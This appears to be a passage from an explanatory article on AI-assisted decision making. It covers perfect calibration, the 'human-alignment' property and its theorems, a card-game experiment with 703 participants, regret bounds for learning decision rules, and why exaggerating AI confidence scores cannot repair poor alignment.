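The AI is perfectly calibrated. When it shows 0.6, the true chance of "yes" averages (0.9 + 0.3)/2 = 0.6, and when it shows 0.4, the chance averages (0 + 0.8)/2 = 0.4. The person's confidence is also informative, because the chance of "yes" averages 0.45 when that confidence is low and 0.55 when it is high.

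Giving the best answer in each case is right (0.9 + 0.7 + 1 + 0.8)/4 = 85% of the time. But when the AI shows 0.6, this means answering "yes" if the person's own confidence is low and "no" if it is high, which a sensible person would not do. The best a sensible person can do is answer "yes" unless both the AI's confidence and their own are low, which is right (0.9 + 0.3 + 1 + 0.8)/4 = 75% of the time. Following only the AI is right 60% of the time, and following only their own judgement is right 55% of the time.

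The numbers in this example are made up, but Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez prove that there are infinitely many situations like it, in which the AI is perfectly calibrated and every sensible rule is worse than the best one. One reversal is enough if it moves the true chance across the point where the best decision changes (here 50%). A better model does not necessarily avoid the problem. It can occur even when the AI's score is the exact probability of "yes" given everything the AI can observe, because the person may know something the AI cannot observe.

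### Human-alignment

To rule out such reversals, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez define a property called human-alignment. An AI has it if the chance of "yes" never falls when the AI's confidence, the person's, or both rise. If a and a′ are two levels of the AI's confidence and h and h′ two levels of the person's,

$$P(\text{yes}\mid a,h)\le P(\text{yes}\mid a',h') \quad \text{whenever } a\le a' \text{ and } h\le h'.$$

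The maximum alignment error is the size of the largest violation. In the example, it is 0.6, because the chance of "yes" falls from 0.9 to 0.3 as the person becomes more confident while the AI's score stays at 0.6.

Their positive theorem states that under perfect human-alignment, at least one sensible rule makes the best possible use of the two confidences. If a right decision is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, an alignment error of δ lowers the accuracy of the best sensible rule by at most 2.5δ. An error of 0.04 therefore lowers accuracy by at most 10 percentage points, while for an error as large as 0.6 the guarantee is useless. (The formal definition of δ also lets a small share of cases be set aside.) The theorem doesn't guarantee that people will find a good sensible rule.

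Developers can achieve human-alignment by calibrating the AI separately at each level of the person's confidence, a form of multicalibration. In the example, the AI would show 0.9 in place of 0.6 and 0 in place of 0.4 when the person's confidence is low. When it is high, the AI would show 0.3 in place of 0.6 and 0.8 in place of 0.4. The person could then answer "yes" whenever the score is above 0.5 and be right 85% of the time. Unlike Vodrahalli and colleagues' exaggeration, this method keeps every score calibrated, but the system needs the person's confidence level as an input before it shows its own score.

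Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez looked for the problem in real decisions by reanalysing 15,063 answers from 471 Americans on the same four tasks. The city task had only one violation of human-alignment, and it was the only task on which people with advice had a higher AUC than the AI alone. The census task had the largest violations, and people with advice had an AUC of 79.9%, compared with 80.0% for the AI. This fits the theory, but the four tasks also differ in subject and difficulty, so the results can't show that alignment was the cause. The researchers ask readers to treat the conclusion with caution.

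### Testing human-alignment with a card game

*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) provides stronger evidence because its experiment deliberately varied alignment. The researchers recruited 703 people for a 24-round card game. In each round, participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 red and black ones, guessed the colour of a card drawn at random from the pile and stated their confidence that it was red. They then saw the AI's estimate, could revise their guess and found out which card had been drawn. Each point was worth 12 pence.

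The researchers calibrated the AI by making half of the piles at each score hold more red cards than the score suggested and half hold fewer by the same amount. They varied alignment by changing how they sampled the 21 cards that people saw. For one group, they biased the sample towards the AI's score, so a pile with more red than the score suggested looked less red than it was. When two piles had the same AI score, this group tended to be less confident in red for the redder pile, a reversal that violates alignment. Another group saw samples biased away from the AI's score, and a third saw unbiased samples.

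A fourth group saw cards biased towards the original AI's score, but with realigned AI scores. To calculate the new scores, the researchers used games played by 302 of the 703 participants. They sorted the games into four levels by the person's confidence, divided each level into five bins by AI score, and replaced each score with the average share of red cards in its bin. The remaining participants made up the four groups, with about 100 in each.

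| Cards shown | AI scores | Maximum alignment error | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased towards the AI's score | original | 0.20 | 0.036 |
| Biased away from the AI's score | original | 0.10 | 0.090 |
| Unbiased | original | 0.06 | 0.055 |
| Biased towards the original AI's score | realigned | 0.12 | 0.033 |

Among the groups with the original scores, the one with the worst alignment had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE), so a developer who looked only at calibration would have ranked it first.

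When their first guess was the less common colour in the pile, participants in the two better-aligned groups switched to the more common colour at least 15 percentage points more often than those in the least aligned group. The evidence favoured a difference in this direction by more than 100 to 1.

But alignment may not explain the whole gap. The groups saw different samples of cards, and bringing the sample closer to the AI's score also brought people's first guesses closer to the AI's. The least aligned group disagreed with the AI less often, so the AI had fewer chances to correct its users. The best sensible rule was also almost equally accurate in every group, so the theorem's limit can't explain a difference this large.

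Realigning the scores gives a cleaner comparison because the researchers changed the AI's numbers but kept the same kind of cards. Realignment raised the rate of good final guesses by only 2 percentage points, whether people had started with the better colour or the worse one. The evidence for an improvement was strong for people who had started with the better colour (over 100 to 1) but weak for those who hadn't (2.6 to 1). Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez expect a larger effect with more calibration data or finer bins. For now, 2 points is the best estimate of what a developer could gain from this correction.

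### Alignment can make a good rule easier to learn

People also have to find the right rule, and human-alignment can reduce the number of things they must learn. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) measures the difficulty of finding the rule by regret, the total benefit a learner loses over T decisions compared with someone who knew the best rule from the start.

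Without alignment, the best answer for one combination of confidences may say nothing about the best answer for another. With H levels of human confidence and B levels of AI confidence, a learner may have to work out all H × B combinations separately. The paper proves that whatever method the learner uses, there are problems on which the expected regret grows at least in proportion to

$$\sqrt{H\,B\,T}$$

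Under perfect alignment, the best rule is much simpler. For each level of the person's confidence, there is one threshold for the AI's score, above which the answer should be "yes". With four levels of human confidence and 100 possible AI scores, the learner needs four thresholds rather than 400 separate answers. The paper gives a learning method whose regret grows no faster than in proportion to

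$$\sqrt{H\,T\log T}$$

The number of AI scores no longer matters, so a developer could show precise percentages without making the task harder to learn, at least by this measure.

Corvelo Benz and colleagues also simulated learning algorithms on data from the card game and the four earlier tasks. An algorithm that assumed perfect alignment could do better than one that made no such assumption, even when only a weaker form of alignment held. The algorithms kept exact records and received the true outcome after every decision, so the result shows that alignment makes the problem easier, but not that people would learn faster.

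### Exaggeration can't repair poor alignment

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez's theory doesn't explain well why uncalibrated scores helped people in the experiments by Vodrahalli and colleagues, though they present it partly as an explanation for that result. Human-alignment depends only on the order of the AI's scores, and the exaggeration formula preserves that order when α is above zero. In the four-case example, a developer could show 0.9 and 0.1 instead of 0.6 and 0.4, and the best sensible rule would still be right 75% of the time.

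Calibrated scores can still lead to poor decisions, because people may give them too little weight or because the scores may combine badly with what people already believe. Exaggeration can offset only the first problem. This is no reason to prefer overconfident scores in general, since exaggeration is likely to improve accuracy only if the AI is clearly more accurate than its users and they rely on it too little. A developer would have to measure both conditions among the system's actual users, and should still explain to them why the displayed score is false.
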